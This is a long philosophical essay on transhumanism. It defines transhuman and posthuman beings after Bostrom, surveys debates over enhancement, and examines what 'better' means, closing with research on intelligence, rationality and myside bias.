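# What a transhuman being would be, and what "better" means when it is said of one

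## What is a transhuman or posthuman being?

Transhumanism is a movement and a body of philosophy whose supporters want people to use science and technology to improve human nature. Their goals are longer healthy lives, stronger minds and bodies, and more control over mood. Nick Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) describes transhumanism as an outgrowth of secular humanism and the Enlightenment. Much of the vocabulary comes from Bostrom, a philosopher who has a stake in the debate as one of the movement's leading defenders.

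For transhumanists, a transhuman is a being in transition from present human capacities towards much greater ones, and a posthuman is a being that has reached them. Writers do not always distinguish the two terms. For example, Alexander Thomas's *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* (2024) applies Bostrom's test for a posthuman to the transhuman.

### Where the words came from

Julian Huxley, the British evolutionary biologist and first director-general of UNESCO, usually gets credit for the term "transhumanism". He sketched the idea in February 1951 as a new religion for the future, lectured on it that year, and published it in a collection of essays in 1957, according to *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Dunér, 2025). Some accounts mistakenly date his first use of the term to 1927. The French article *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016) reports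 the correction and a suggestion that Huxley may have found the word in the Canadian essayist W. D. Lighthall's writing from 1940.

Huxley wanted "man remaining man, but transcending himself", yet he expected an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, an extinct early human.

The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, gave "transhuman" its sense of a halfway stage by reading it as short for "transitional human". In a 1989 book he listed the signs of such a person, which included prostheses, plastic surgery, heavy use of telecommunications, frequent world travel, androgyny, test-tube conception, and the absence of religious belief. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, remarks that nobody ever explained why plastic surgery and frequent flying should bring anyone closer to posthumanity. The complaint is fair, because most of FM-2030's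 signs describe a way of living, and hardly any concern what a person can do.

The modern movement took its name from an essay that the philosopher Max More published in 1990. He defined transhumanism as a family of philosophies of life that seek to continue the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form and limits through science and technology, guided by "life-promoting principles and values". In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More suggests reading the word as two words run together. "Trans-humanism" keeps the humanist trust in reason and progress, while "transhuman-ism" goes further than Huxley, who held that man would remain man, and adds the aim of becoming something that the word "human" no longer accurately describes.

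More holds that the movement coined its name independently and that Huxley never developed his idea into a philosophical position. Dunér disagrees, at least in part, arguing that Huxley promoted a worldview of this kind for decades. Her working hypothesis is that transhumanism took shape in his mind before others shared it.

None of these writers fixed a point at which a person becomes transhuman. Thomas observes that in a sense we already are, because we live much longer than our ancestors did and have so much knowledge within easy reach. The word describes a direction of change. To ask whether a changed being would be better, we need a description of that being, and "posthuman" is more useful for that.

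### Bostrom's definition of a posthuman

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, offers a definition precise enough to argue with. He starts from three "general central capacities":

- Healthspan is the capacity to remain fully healthy, active and productive, in mind as well as body.
- Cognition takes in memory, reasoning and attention, and also special faculties such as the capacity to understand and appreciate music, humour or mathematics.
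- Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond "with appropriate affect" to situations and to other people.

A posthuman capacity is a capacity of one of these kinds "greatly exceeding the maximum attainable by any current human being" without new technology. A posthuman is any being with at least one such capacity.

Posthuman capacities are measured against the best that a living human can reach, not the average. A pill that gave everybody the memory of the current world champion would therefore produce no posthumans. The comparison also concerns what a being can do, regardless of what it chooses to do. Bostrom points out that someone could have the capacity for a very long and healthy life and decide at some point to stop using it.

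He gives no figure for "greatly", but he comes closest when discussing healthspan. He reasons that some people already stay healthy, active and productive until about 70, so a posthuman healthspan must extend far beyond that age. Jeanne Calment lived to 122, but this does not raise the threshold to 122, because she had lost much of the vigour of her twenties. Someone in full vigour at 300 would qualify on any reading of "greatly", but whether someone in full vigour at 110 would qualify is debatable.

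Cognition is harder to measure because there are many cognitive capacities, they affect one another, and having more of one is not always clearly better. Bostrom concedes, for example, that it is not obvious how easily a person should forget certain facts and experiences.

Bostrom acknowledges that emotion is the hardest capacity to define. Everyone would agree that lifting a person out of suicidal depression improves her emotional capacities. Beyond such cases, the answer depends on what sort of character one admires, and Bostrom describes posthuman emotional capacity as much more "excellent" than any current human could achieve unaided. He thinks there may also be valuable emotions that our brains are not built to have, and compares us to children who cannot see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. He may be right, but his definition requires us to judge a being better before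 we can call it posthuman because of its emotions, whereas calling it posthuman because it has been healthy for three centuries is more or less a statement of fact.

The rule that one capacity is enough lets in some odd company. Imagine a being that remembers everything it has ever read and is about as kind as the average neighbour. It qualifies, at least if an enormous gain in memory counts as an enormous gain in cognition, a point which Bostrom does not settle. So does a healthy 300-year-old of average mind, who may have used the time well or may have spent it complaining. Nor does he put a floor under the remaining capacities. A being that reasoned far better than any human, and had less fellow feeling than most, would be posthuman too. A being of colossal strength with ordinary health, intellect and feelings would not, since strength is not on the list. (Bostrom allows that other capacities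 may matter just as much, and More does include vastly greater physical capability in his own picture of posthumans.)

The definition requires little, which is easy to miss because Bostrom's portrait in the same paper includes much more. He asks the reader to imagine changing gradually. At first you concentrate better, hear more in music, feel warmer towards those you love, and set up a local group to help political prisoners. Later you celebrate your 170th birthday, stronger than ever, having invented new forms of art, and you give your time to reducing the suffering of wild animals. This is an attractive person, but a being could meet the definition without the campaigning or the sympathy. Whether greater capacities tend to bring such things with them is a separate, empirical question.

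Bostrom's claim about posthumans is correspondingly limited. He holds that some possible posthuman ways of being would be very good, and says that others could be wretched, just as some human lives are. (He also argues that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive, which a later section takes up.) He calls a life good if it goes well for whoever lives it, leaving aside its effects on other people. He also assumes that the posthuman lives among other posthumans, in a society that suits them. So even if he is right, a posthuman life that is very good for the one living it might still be unpleasant for those nearby.

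### Moderate and radical enhancement

An enhancement is a change intended to improve a person, though philosophers disagree about what counts as improvement, as the next section explains. In debates over the ethics of enhancement, the word usually has a narrower meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), in its 2025 revision, uses it only for biomedical interventions that go beyond what health requires. These interventions target particular traits rather than the whole person, so improving one trait can make another worse. The entry's example is greater altruism that weakens a person's ability to survive.

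In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), the philosopher Nicholas Agar distinguishes moderate from radical enhancement. Moderate enhancement raises a person's powers to levels "within or close to what is currently possible" for humans, while radical enhancement raises them "to levels that greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings" (both quoted in the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). Agar accepts some moderate enhancement but opposes the radical kind, and he grants that the boundary between them is vague.

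This distinction depends on the level a person ends up at, however far she has come. If a woman with a poor memory acquires the best memory found among humans, the enhancement is still moderate, even though it may change her life completely. The early stage of Bostrom's story is moderate in Agar's sense because everything stays within the natural human range, while the 170th birthday belongs to the radical part. Agar worries about what people would lose through radical enhancement. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, he argues that many of the things we value presuppose human-level capacities. His example is Jane Austen's novels, which we care about because of what we learn from them about human beings.

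García-Barranquero and Alonso Fernández (2025) argue in *Differentiating Human Enhancement and Transhumanism* that transhumanists differ from other supporters of enhancement in their purpose, rather than in how radical a change they favour. A transhumanist can welcome small changes as steps towards a new kind of being, while someone else can support a large change for its direct benefits without wanting to leave humanity behind. They suggest that a transhumanist offered 200 years of life or 1,000 would generally take the 1,000. Other supporters of enhancement might prefer 200, as long enough to finish what people now leave undone and still not so unlike the life we have. This picture of transhumanists may be too neat, since they differ a good deal among themselves, but it explains why so many defenders of enhancement decline the label.

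Some proposed routes to enhancement are much more speculative than others. Drugs might improve memory, concentration or mood. Genetic methods range from testing embryos before implantation to altering genes that later generations would inherit. Brain devices would connect a person's brain directly to a computer. Uploading, which is hypothetical, would mean scanning a brain in fine detail, reconstructing its network of neurons, and running that network on a powerful computer so that the mind continued as software. Bostrom notes that transhumanists disagree about whether the original person would survive the transfer.

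### Transhumanists and bioconservatives

Bostrom divides the debate, "crudely" by his own account, into two camps. One camp, the transhumanists, wants enhancement technologies to be widely available. They want adults to decide for themselves which to use, a right they call morphological freedom, and they want parents normally to decide for their children-to-be. They can hold these views without assuming that all will go well. The 2009 Transhumanist Declaration warns that some futures could destroy most of what we value. Transhumanists disagree about politics. Some are libertarians, and others, such as the sociologist James Hughes, want governments to regulate the technologies for safety and make sure everyone benefits.

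Bioconservatives oppose using technology to modify human nature, and many of them favour broad bans. Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, holds that our given nature deserves special respect, and he fears that mastery over it would leave people comfortable and shallow, without loves or longings. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama argues that liberal democracy depends on a quality all humans share, "Factor X", which grounds their equal dignity, and he fears that enhancement could destroy it. George Annas and two fellow bioethicists foresee violence, either because posthumans would treat the unenhanced as fit for slavery or because the unenhanced would attack first.

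Bostrom replies to Kass that nature's gifts include cancer, dementia and our own capacity for cruelty. This refutes the idea that whatever is natural is good, but it is a weaker answer to the narrower worry that something valuable might gradually be lost without anyone noticing. In his history of the movement, Bostrom allows that transhumanists should perhaps be more sensitive to that worry. He answers Fukuyama that Western societies have extended full moral status to women, to non-white people and to men without property, without taking it from anyone else. He points out to Annas that the tallest nine-tenths of the population could gang up on the shortest tenth but do not. The comparison is weak because tall people have no great advantage in running a country. Bostrom treats the case of a being powerful enough to take over the planet separately, and says its maker would have a duty to ensure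 that it had humane inclinations, so he does not assume that great capacities would bring them.

The two camps agree on several points. Both condemn the coercive eugenics of the twentieth century, under which American states forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963. Both accept ordinary medicine and worry about side effects, although Bostrom observes that bioconservatives fear the technology's success more than its failure. Many writers, including Agar and Thomas, belong to neither camp. Thomas complains that transhumanists give too little attention to the capitalist economy in which people would develop and sell these technologies.

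### Questions the definition leaves open

If we knew only that a being was posthuman, we would know that it far surpasses every present human in at least one respect, but not which one. Even if we learned that it reasoned far better than we do, we would not know whether it was also wiser, kinder, or a better citizen. If it had gained memory but lost sympathy, we would still have to decide whether it was better on the whole. Bostrom does not say how to weigh a gain in one capacity against a loss in another, and he does not need to, since he only has to show that some posthuman lives would be good.

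The definition also leaves open who decides which emotional responses are "appropriate". Present humans may be poor judges of feelings they have never had, and posthumans would be judging in their own favour. It is also unclear whether a posthuman would still be human. Bostrom thinks it might be, if the word is used generously, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the question of whether it belongs to the species *Homo sapiens* from the question of whether it is a person with rights and duties. Nor does the definition settle whether several minds joined together would count as one posthuman being or as many.

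## What does "better" mean when it is said of a person?

A being with a stronger memory and less sympathy than its neighbours is better in one way and worse in another. Whether it is a better being or a better person depends on what "better" means in those phrases. Much of the modern discussion goes back to a short paper about the logic of adjectives.

### Good of its kind

The British philosopher Peter Geach argues in *Good and Evil* (1956) that "good" is what he calls an attributive adjective, one whose standard depends on its noun. "Big" is another, since a big flea is not a big animal. "Red", however, means the same whatever noun follows it. If Geach sees from a distance that an object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. They could not discover that something is a good car by having one report that it is good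 and the other that it is a car.

Geach concludes that being good or bad always means being a good or bad thing of some kind, even when the speaker leaves the noun out. If we hear that a man called Seggie is good, we normally take this to mean that he is a good man, but among hunters it might mean that he is a good deer-stalker.

Geach argues that "good" has the same meaning whatever noun it describes, even though what makes a thing good depends on the kind of thing it is. He compares it to "the square of", which has a single meaning even though we square 2 by doubling it and 3 by tripling it. Each number has only one square, and similarly, anyone who knows what knives are for can work out what a good knife is, whether or not they want one. Calling a man a good burglar describes him without recommending him.

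Some nouns, such as Geach's examples "thing" and "event", are too empty to supply a standard of goodness. He thinks it makes no sense to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good or bad event. It was bad for Caesar as a living creature, good for him as a man who hoped that people would worship him, and either a good or a bad act by his killers. "Being" seems about as empty as "thing". If Geach is right, "a better being" has no definite meaning until somebody supplies a more specific noun, such as "reasoner", "friend" or "citizen", and the same being may be a good reasoner but a bad friend.

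Critics reply that we sometimes call things bad without any such noun in mind. A person can think a nuclear missile evil while admitting that it is an excellent missile. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who developed Geach's view in work published in 1997 and 2008, argues that whatever is good is good in some way, and that being good of its kind is only one of the ways. A thing can also be good for somebody, or good for some use. The missile is good as a missile and very bad for the people it hits. Philosophers still dispute whether there is plain goodness as well, but even if there is, it is useful to ask in what way a transhuman would be better when someone claims that it would be better than we are.

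### Does "human being" set a standard?

The word "knife" provides a standard for judging knives because people make them for cutting. Geach admits that "human being" is a harder case, but he thinks the difficulty can be overcome. He points out that a person may never have to choose a knife or a chess move, and so may never care what makes one good. But everyone has to choose how to act, whatever they want, so calling a way of acting good or bad is relevant to a choice nobody can avoid. Geach does not say what makes a human action good.

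Followers of Aristotle look for the answer in how our species lives. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Philippa Foot compares human beings with other living things. A wolf that eats with the pack but takes no part in the hunt is defective as a wolf. Human beings depend on one another's promises, so a person who cannot keep them has a comparable defect. Groll and Lott apply this approach to enhancement. They distinguish what is statistically common among humans from what they call human form, and argue that whatever belongs to human form is part of what is good for humans. If so, an enhancement that eliminated some part of the form would take away part of our good, whatever else it gave us.

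*Moral Enhancement and the Human Condition* (2018) contains a stronger argument, aimed at proposals to make people morally better. The argument is that all our judgements of human excellence rest on the human form of life, so a radical change in that form of life would remove the basis for those judgements, including the judgement that the change was an enhancement. This has some force, since a posthuman might be so unlike us that "better human" no longer applied to it, just as an eagle is not a better owl. But other kinds of comparison would still be possible. If the posthuman tormented its human neighbours, they could know that this was bad for them without a theory of its species.

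The sceptics deny that "human being" sets any standard. In 1998 James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, asked why we should not make better human beings if we knew how to do it by adding genes. Hauskeller (2013) starts *Better Humans?* from this question because it seems to leave no room for objection. He observes that the phrase "human enhancement" suggests that improving an ability, such as concentration, also improves the human being as such, and he doubts that it does. In a review of the book, Finn Janning cites Hauskeller's example of a tennis player who wins most of her matches. She is a good tennis player, but this does not make her a good human.

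*Limits to human enhancement* (Hofmann, 2017) reports the reasoning behind the doubt. A human being, unlike a coffee machine, has no definite purpose. Thinking is characteristic of humans, and being prevented from thinking is bad for them, but it does not follow that thinking more would make them better. Even the Aristotelian has trouble showing that more would be better. Foot's idle wolf lacks something that wolves need. A wolf that hunted ten times as well as any other would lack nothing, but it is far from obvious that it would be a better wolf, and it might soon kill all the deer it feeds on. We can use a standard taken from the life of a species to judge when a creature has too little of something, but it gives much less guidance about amounts that no member of the species has ever had.

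Hofmann also collects objections to treating human nature as a guide. Some resemble Bostrom's reply to Kass that not all of nature's gifts are good, and others point out that the human genome keeps changing. Hofmann does not think these objections settle the matter, and Foot can accept both points, since she needs to claim only that some ways of living suit creatures like us.

### Five ways of being better

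Someone who says that a change would make a person better may be making any of five claims.

- More of a capacity: she remembers, sees or calculates more than she did.
- Better at a task: she gets better results at something, such as surgery or chess.
- Better for its possessor: her own life goes better.
- Morally better: her motives, judgement or conduct improve by some moral standard, though people disagree about the standard.
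- Better for others: the people her actions affect are better off.

A drug that doubles an insurance salesman's memory for what people tell him increases one of his capacities. It also makes him better at selling, since he can now ask after every customer's grandchildren by name. He may be no happier, because he also remembers every slight. If he uses what he knows to talk lonely widowers into policies they don't need, he is morally worse and his customers are worse off, though his employer would still call the drug a success. If the policies were cheap and useful, his customers would be better off, even if he were miserable and cared only about his commission.

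Each claim needs its own evidence. A memory test can show that the salesman remembers more, and his sales figures can show that he sells more, but neither is evidence that he is living well or treating people decently. Even improving a capacity does not always make someone better at a task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of faster reflexes, which might help a military pilot in combat but make an airline pilot more likely to make errors. A morally better person is not always better for others either, since a kind doctor with a false theory can do great harm.

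### Three accounts of enhancement

Philosophers who define "enhancement" have mostly based their definitions on one of these claims. *When is diminishment a form of enhancement?* (Earp, Sandberg and colleagues, 2014) sets out three of the main definitions.

On the functional-augmentative account, an intervention is an enhancement if it makes a capacity do more of what it normally does. For example, a drug that helps people remember longer lists enhances memory. This is the first claim in the list above, and its advantage is that we can often settle it by measurement.

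On the beyond-health account, which Earp and colleagues call the "not-medicine" approach, an enhancement improves human form or functioning beyond what a person needs for good health. This definition is meant to mark where medicine's obligations stop, but the line is hard to draw. In *Well-being and enhancement*, Anna Hirsch (2025) repeats a standard example in which giving growth hormone to a boy who lacks it because of a disorder is treatment, while giving it to a boy who is short because of his genes is enhancement, even though other children may bully both equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether engineers should make powered wheelchairs slow down and stop at the distance where a walker would tire, so that they do not "enhance" their users. Vaccines can raise resistance to disease above the normal level, yet they count as medicine. Nor does the line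 separate larger improvements from smaller ones, since a patient who recovers her sight gains far more than a healthy person whose eyesight becomes slightly sharper.

On the welfarist account, which Julian Savulescu, Anders Sandberg and Guy Kahane proposed in 2011, an enhancement is any change in a person's biology or psychology that raises the chances of a good life in the relevant circumstances. Here the standard is what is good for the possessor. It makes no difference whether the person was ill, or whether a capacity went up or down. Most medical treatment counts as enhancement, and a rise in IQ that leaves a person's prospects no better does not. The three accounts can give different verdicts on the same case:

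| Case | Functional-augmentative | Beyond-health | Welfarist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery restores a patient's lost sight | Yes | No, it is treatment | Yes, in almost every case |
| A stimulant sharpens a healthy student's concentration | Yes | Yes | Only if her life is likely to go better |
| A drug weakens a healthy performer's stage fright | No, if the target is the stress response | Yes | Yes, if performing matters to her life |
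| An implanted magnet lets its owner sense magnetic fields | Doubtful, since no existing capacity increases | Yes | Only if his life is likely to go better |

### When less is better

Sandberg, Kahane and Savulescu wrote the paper with Earp, so they are defending their own definition. They support it with cases in which a person plausibly gains by losing some of a capacity. One is the use of propranolol, a beta-blocker, to reduce the emotional force of soldiers' memories of war. Another is a woman whose partner beats her. She may know she is in danger and still be unable to stop loving him, and a drug that weakened the attachment might help her leave. This "anti-love" drug is a proposal, and Earp and his co-authors do not claim that all the interventions they discuss are possible yet.

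Sympathy can also be excessive. Some grief and trauma counsellors become so exhausted by their clients' pain that they can no longer do their job, and a person may focus so much on other people's feelings that she neglects her own basic needs. An extreme memory for the events of one's own life can also interfere with everyday life.

Earp and colleagues argue that these people need not be unwell to benefit from the drug. Many concert performers take beta-blockers before they play, though their stress reaction may be quite ordinary. It is a nuisance only because they have to hold a bow steady in front of an audience. Earp and colleagues suggest that such cases are likely wherever our surroundings have changed since our traits evolved. Strong hunger was useful when food was scarce, but it leads to obesity when cheap calories are everywhere. They conclude that any trait probably has a range of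 best levels in given conditions, and that a person can be above or below it.

The cases refute the idea that increasing a capacity is always good for the person who has it, but they are less persuasive as advice. The woman's main problem is a violent man, and changing her circumstances may be a better remedy than changing her brain. The authors accept this as a general point. But if circumstances matter this much, a trait that improves one person's life will make another's worse, and no list of enhancements can hold for everyone.

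### Objections to making enhancement good by definition

If enhancement is good for a person by definition, it becomes strange to ask whether an enhancement might be bad for her. Hirsch objects that a definition is supposed to give both sides of a dispute a common starting point, and that people who are not welfarists have no reason to accept this one. The bioethicist Hazem Zohny defends the account only as a definition. He says, and Savulescu and his colleagues agree, that calling something an enhancement does not mean we should permit it, since justice or other people's interests may count against it. Hirsch replies that Zohny breaks his own restriction by claiming elsewhere that the account supplies concrete reasons for prioritizing some interventions over others.

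Her most damaging objection is that the defenders of the account never say what well-being is. The three main philosophical theories are that it consists in pleasure, in getting what one wants, or in having certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, that are good for people whether they want them or not. Zohny and those who proposed the account reply that the theories often agree in practice. This reply is reasonable for blindness or chronic pain, which are bad for most people on all three theories, but weak for posthumans. For example, a drug that made someone blissfully content to stare at a wall for life would be very good for them if well-being is pleasure, but very bad for them if it depends on things like knowledge and friendship.

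The account also fails to distinguish a life that is good for the person living it from a life that is good in a wider sense. Hirsch gives the example of somebody who gives up her own well-being for other people. We may well admire her life as a good one, though it was not good for her. The distinction matters when the proposed change is moral. A treatment that made a selfish man generous might leave him poorer and more anxious. If so, the welfarist account would not count it as an enhancement, no matter how much better he treated other people.

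Other critics think the definition covers too much. An essay in The Philosopher objects that virtually anything that leaves us slightly better off would count as an enhancement. It favors a functional account because some improvements are enhancements on any sensible view. Its examples are working at a high cognitive level for several days without sleep, having the strength of ten people, and living in good health beyond 120. These are large increases, but whether they would be good for anyone is a separate question. The functional account usefully lets us establish that a change has increased a capacity and then argue about whether to welcome it. The danger is that people may skip the argument because "enhancement" sounds like praise.

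### When "more" passes for "better"

Hofmann argues that writers on enhancement regularly present augmentation as though it were improvement. He follows the historian Michael Bess in distinguishing the two, with augmentation being a matter of quantity and improvement a matter of value. One of his examples is the suggestion that we might give everybody a photographic memory. People would remember more detail, but whether that would benefit them depends on what they would do with it.

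Hofmann also uses literary examples, including Tithonus, who received eternal life in Greek myth and found it meaningless. This example is weak against transhumanists, because in the usual version the gods forgot to give him eternal youth, and Bostrom's idea of healthspan requires both. Hofmann's more serious argument is that whoever proposes to improve people should state what will become better and show that the change will bring it about. He directs this at welfarists as well. Adding "less" to "more" still does not explain what is good, and whether altering a given trait would raise anyone's well-being remains an empirical question. He adds that what is good for one person may be bad for a group.

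Kahane and Savulescu accuse their opponents of status quo bias, of treating our ignorance of what would be better as a reason to stay as we are. They add that critics who fear losing something valuable, such as solidarity, should welcome attempts to increase it. Hofmann answers that people who claim an improvement have to justify the claim, and that assuming change is good would also be a bias. He is right about this, but his demand for evidence does not show that the present level of any human trait is the best one, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were.

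The enhancers' best reply is that some capacities are useful for almost anything a person might want to do. Allen Buchanan and his co-authors call them general-purpose means in *From Chance to Choice* (2000). A good memory, self-control and clear reasoning help the nun, the engineer and the parent alike, and we can see this without agreeing about the purpose of human life. Hirsch reports that Savulescu and his colleagues argue that people of average intelligence are better able to participate fully in a technologically advanced society than people of below-average intelligence. They grant that intelligence does not automatically make people happier, but cite studies indicating that it protects against health problems.

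It is therefore reasonable to expect that a moderate gain in such a capacity will usually be good for the person who gets it, but this does not show that the gain makes them a better being. Some of the benefit comes from being ahead of others, and Bess distinguishes this competitive advantage from intrinsic benefit. If a high IQ helps people get the best jobs, raising everyone's IQ will not give everyone the best jobs. The evidence also comes from people within the present human range, so we can infer little from it about levels far above that range. Finally, a capacity that serves almost any aim will also serve bad ones, as memory, self-control and clear reasoning serve Geach's good burglar.

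Hauskeller goes further than Hofmann. In a review of *Better Humans?*, Jonny Anomaly summarises Hauskeller as saying that there are no better people, only people who are better at certain tasks. Hauskeller's reasons are that people value different traits and that improving one trait may weaken another. Someone who becomes more compassionate may notice more suffering and so become less cheerful. Anomaly replies that unwanted side effects do not make a change bad overall. Doctors and patients weigh gains against losses whenever they choose a treatment, and people could choose among packages of traits in the same way. Some would benefit from more motivation, others from a greater ability to relax. This answers the argument from trade-offs, but disagreement about values is a harder problem, because people who agree on what the gains and losses are may still weigh them differently.

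### Weighing one quality against another

If we could score two beings, A and B, out of ten for reasoning, kindness and contentment, we could get a total for each by multiplying each score by a weight for how much that quality matters and adding the results.

| | Reasoning | Kindness | Contentment | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
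| B | 9 | 4 | 5 | 7.2 | 4.7 |

Someone who cares most about reasoning uses the first set of weights, which puts B well ahead, while someone who cares most about kindness uses the second, which puts A slightly ahead. These two people agree on all the facts about A and B. Since B is four points ahead on reasoning and one point behind on kindness, A scores higher only if a point of kindness counts for more than four points of reasoning. We could not find out whether it does by testing A and B further.

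Some comparisons need no weights. Suppose C scores 9 for reasoning, 5 for kindness and 5 for contentment. C equals A in kindness and contentment and is better at reasoning, so C has the higher total as long as reasoning counts for anything. Philosophers and economists call this dominance. It is the safest ground for calling one being better than another, but it depends on having a complete list of qualities. If C turned out to be less honest than A, C would no longer dominate A. A posthuman in Bostrom's sense need not dominate us either, since one outstanding capacity is enough to qualify.

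Adding the scores also requires a common unit for kindness and reasoning, and nobody has one. If we removed the ceiling of ten and gave B a posthuman 90 for reasoning, B would beat A by 12.8 to 5 even on the weights that favour kindness, because that one score would outweigh all the others. We might conclude that B was magnificent, or that adding up was the wrong method. Many people would say that reasoning is worth having in a kind being and alarming in a cruel one. If so, its value depends on the kindness that goes with it, and no fixed weight can express that value.

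Perhaps, then, neither A nor B is better. That would not make them equally good. If they were, the slightest improvement in A, such as a little more contentment, would make A better than B. Yet someone who could not rank them before may still be unable to rank them after so small a change. One explanation is that A and B are incomparable, meaning that no value relation, such as better, worse or equally good, holds between them.

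The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argues for another explanation. A version of B that scores only 1 for reasoning is plainly worse than A, so the two are comparable. If its reasoning score then rises to 9 in tiny steps, Chang finds it implausible that any one step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. She concludes that A and B are comparable. Since neither is better and they are not equal, they must stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Critics distrust the argument because the same reasoning would show that a heap of sand stays a heap however many grains are removed, since removing a single grain never seems to stop it being one.

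## Would a more intelligent being think better?

Giving a being a single score for reasoning assumes that the different parts of good thinking go together. They often do, which is the best reason to expect a more intelligent being to think better than we do. But psychologists have found one serious fault in reasoning that seems to be as bad in very intelligent people as in anyone else. Some attempts to improve one mental skill with drugs or electrical stimulation have also made another worse.

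### Intelligence, rationality and wisdom

An intelligence test consists of problems that somebody else has chosen, such as completing a pattern, explaining a word or repeating a list of digits backwards. The problems have agreed answers, and the person taking the test has no reason to want a particular answer to be correct. In ordinary life, people often have to notice that there is a problem, decide what they want, and judge evidence about questions where they badly want a particular answer to be true.

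*Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) defines rational thinking as adopting appropriate goals, acting appropriately given one's goals and beliefs, and holding beliefs that fit the available evidence. A brilliant engineer who stakes his savings on a system for winning at roulette fails by this standard. IQ tests do not directly measure overconfidence, prudence or fairness towards evidence. Critics often complain that the tests leave out creativity and empathy, but Stanovich and his co-authors think this concedes too much, because it suggests that the tests cover everything important about thinking itself.

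Wisdom is harder to define. It usually means good judgement about what is worth pursuing and a sense of how much one does not know. A man who spends ten years and most of his money suing his brother over a hedge may have accurate beliefs about the law and choose his tactics well, but few people would call him wise. The definition of rationality includes some of wisdom because it requires "appropriate goals". But no test of wisdom is as widely accepted as IQ tests, and most of the evidence concerns the other two parts of the definition.

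### Why cognitive abilities tend to rise together

The optimist's case starts from a finding that the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported more than a century ago. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, even when the tests look as different as vocabulary and the rotation of shapes. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. They call the common factor behind the scores *g*, for general intelligence. In the simplest model,

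score on a test = (loading × *g*) + a part specific to that test

where the loading shows how closely the test follows *g*. If we put all the scores on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. (A correlation of 0 means that two scores are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step.) Two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 would therefore have a correlation of 0.56. If a woman scored two standard deviations above average on one of them, our best guess would be that she was a little over one standard deviation above average on the other.

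Stanovich and his colleagues, who are sceptical about how much we can learn from IQ tests, agree that psychologists rarely find a mental process unrelated to intelligence. So if we met somebody with an exceptional memory and a gift for calculation, we could reasonably bet that she was good at other kinds of thinking too.

A good memory is weaker evidence of other mental abilities if it came from a device. The factor *g* summarises how people differ from one another, so we can't infer from it what would happen if we altered one ability in one person. People with long arms tend to have long legs, but surgically lengthening someone's arms would not lengthen their legs. Psychologists disagree about whether *g* reflects a single property of the brain or many processes that overlap or help one another. An enhancement that acted on whatever underlies *g* might improve thinking in general, while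 one that acted on memory alone might produce Bostrom's lopsided posthuman, who remembers everything but is otherwise ordinary.

### Favouring one's own side

The clearest exception to the general pattern is myside bias, the tendency to find and judge evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. In the 1980s and early 1990s, David Perkins and his colleagues asked people to list arguments on an issue. More intelligent people listed more arguments, but intelligence was much less closely related to how many they listed against their own position. Paul Klaczynski and his colleagues later asked people to criticise descriptions of flawed experiments. Those with greater verbal ability wrote better criticisms whether or not they liked an experiment's conclusion, but they were just as inclined as others to be harsher when they disliked it.

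Stanovich and West also looked for myside bias in students' everyday beliefs. Smokers were less likely than other students to acknowledge that second-hand smoke is harmful, and George W. Bush's voters were more likely than John Kerry's to think that invading Iraq had made Americans safer. The researchers found the bias on 15 such questions, and the higher-ability group did not show less of it than the lower-ability group on any of them. The two experiments published in 2007 included over 1,400 students, according to The Wright Initiative's *Myside bias example*.

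In another experiment, Stanovich and West told one group that a certain German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other vehicle in a crash. Asked whether the United States should ban it, 78.4 per cent said yes. They told a second group that the Ford Explorer, the car the statistic was really about, was just as dangerous, and only 51.4 per cent said Germany should ban it. Participants of above-median intelligence showed this bias as much as those below the median. Part of the gap of 27 percentage points may come from a reluctance to tell another country what to do, which is not obviously an error, but that would not explain the result for the smokers.

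Intelligence does help when people know that they have to set their opinions aside. In one task, people are told to suppose that all things that are smoked are good for the health and that cigarettes are smoked. They then judge whether it follows that cigarettes are good for the health. It does follow, even though the conclusion is false. Given these instructions, people of higher ability are better at ignoring what they know about cigarettes. Stanovich and his colleagues explain that setting a belief aside takes mental effort, and that more intelligent people have more capacity for this. But people have to recognize that the effort is necessary, and outside courtrooms they are seldom told that it is.

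The same explanation may apply to other biases. Stanovich and Toplak (2023) recall in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* that almost every bias in their earliest studies correlated with intelligence. Yet the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* describes several classic biases as "quite independent of intelligence" when each participant sees only one version of a problem. One is framing, in which the wording of the same options changes people's choices. Participants who see both wordings can notice that they describe the same options, a hint that those who see only one don't get.

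Most of these participants were university students, which weakens the evidence. When everybody in a sample is fairly intelligent, a real correlation can look smaller than it is. Stanovich and his colleagues accept this, but point out that several of the correlations were zero, which is surprising even among students. We can infer less from the results about people of very low intelligence.

The evidence that open-minded people are less prone to myside bias is poor. Stanovich and Toplak measured actively open-minded thinking, a disposition to look for reasons against one's own view and take them seriously. People who scored high on it were less prone to most biases, but their myside bias was about the same as everyone else's. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* even reports slightly more myside bias among people with open-minded dispositions, although the association was no longer significant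 after controlling for political party. These scales rely on self-report, and perhaps people are poor judges of their own open-mindedness.

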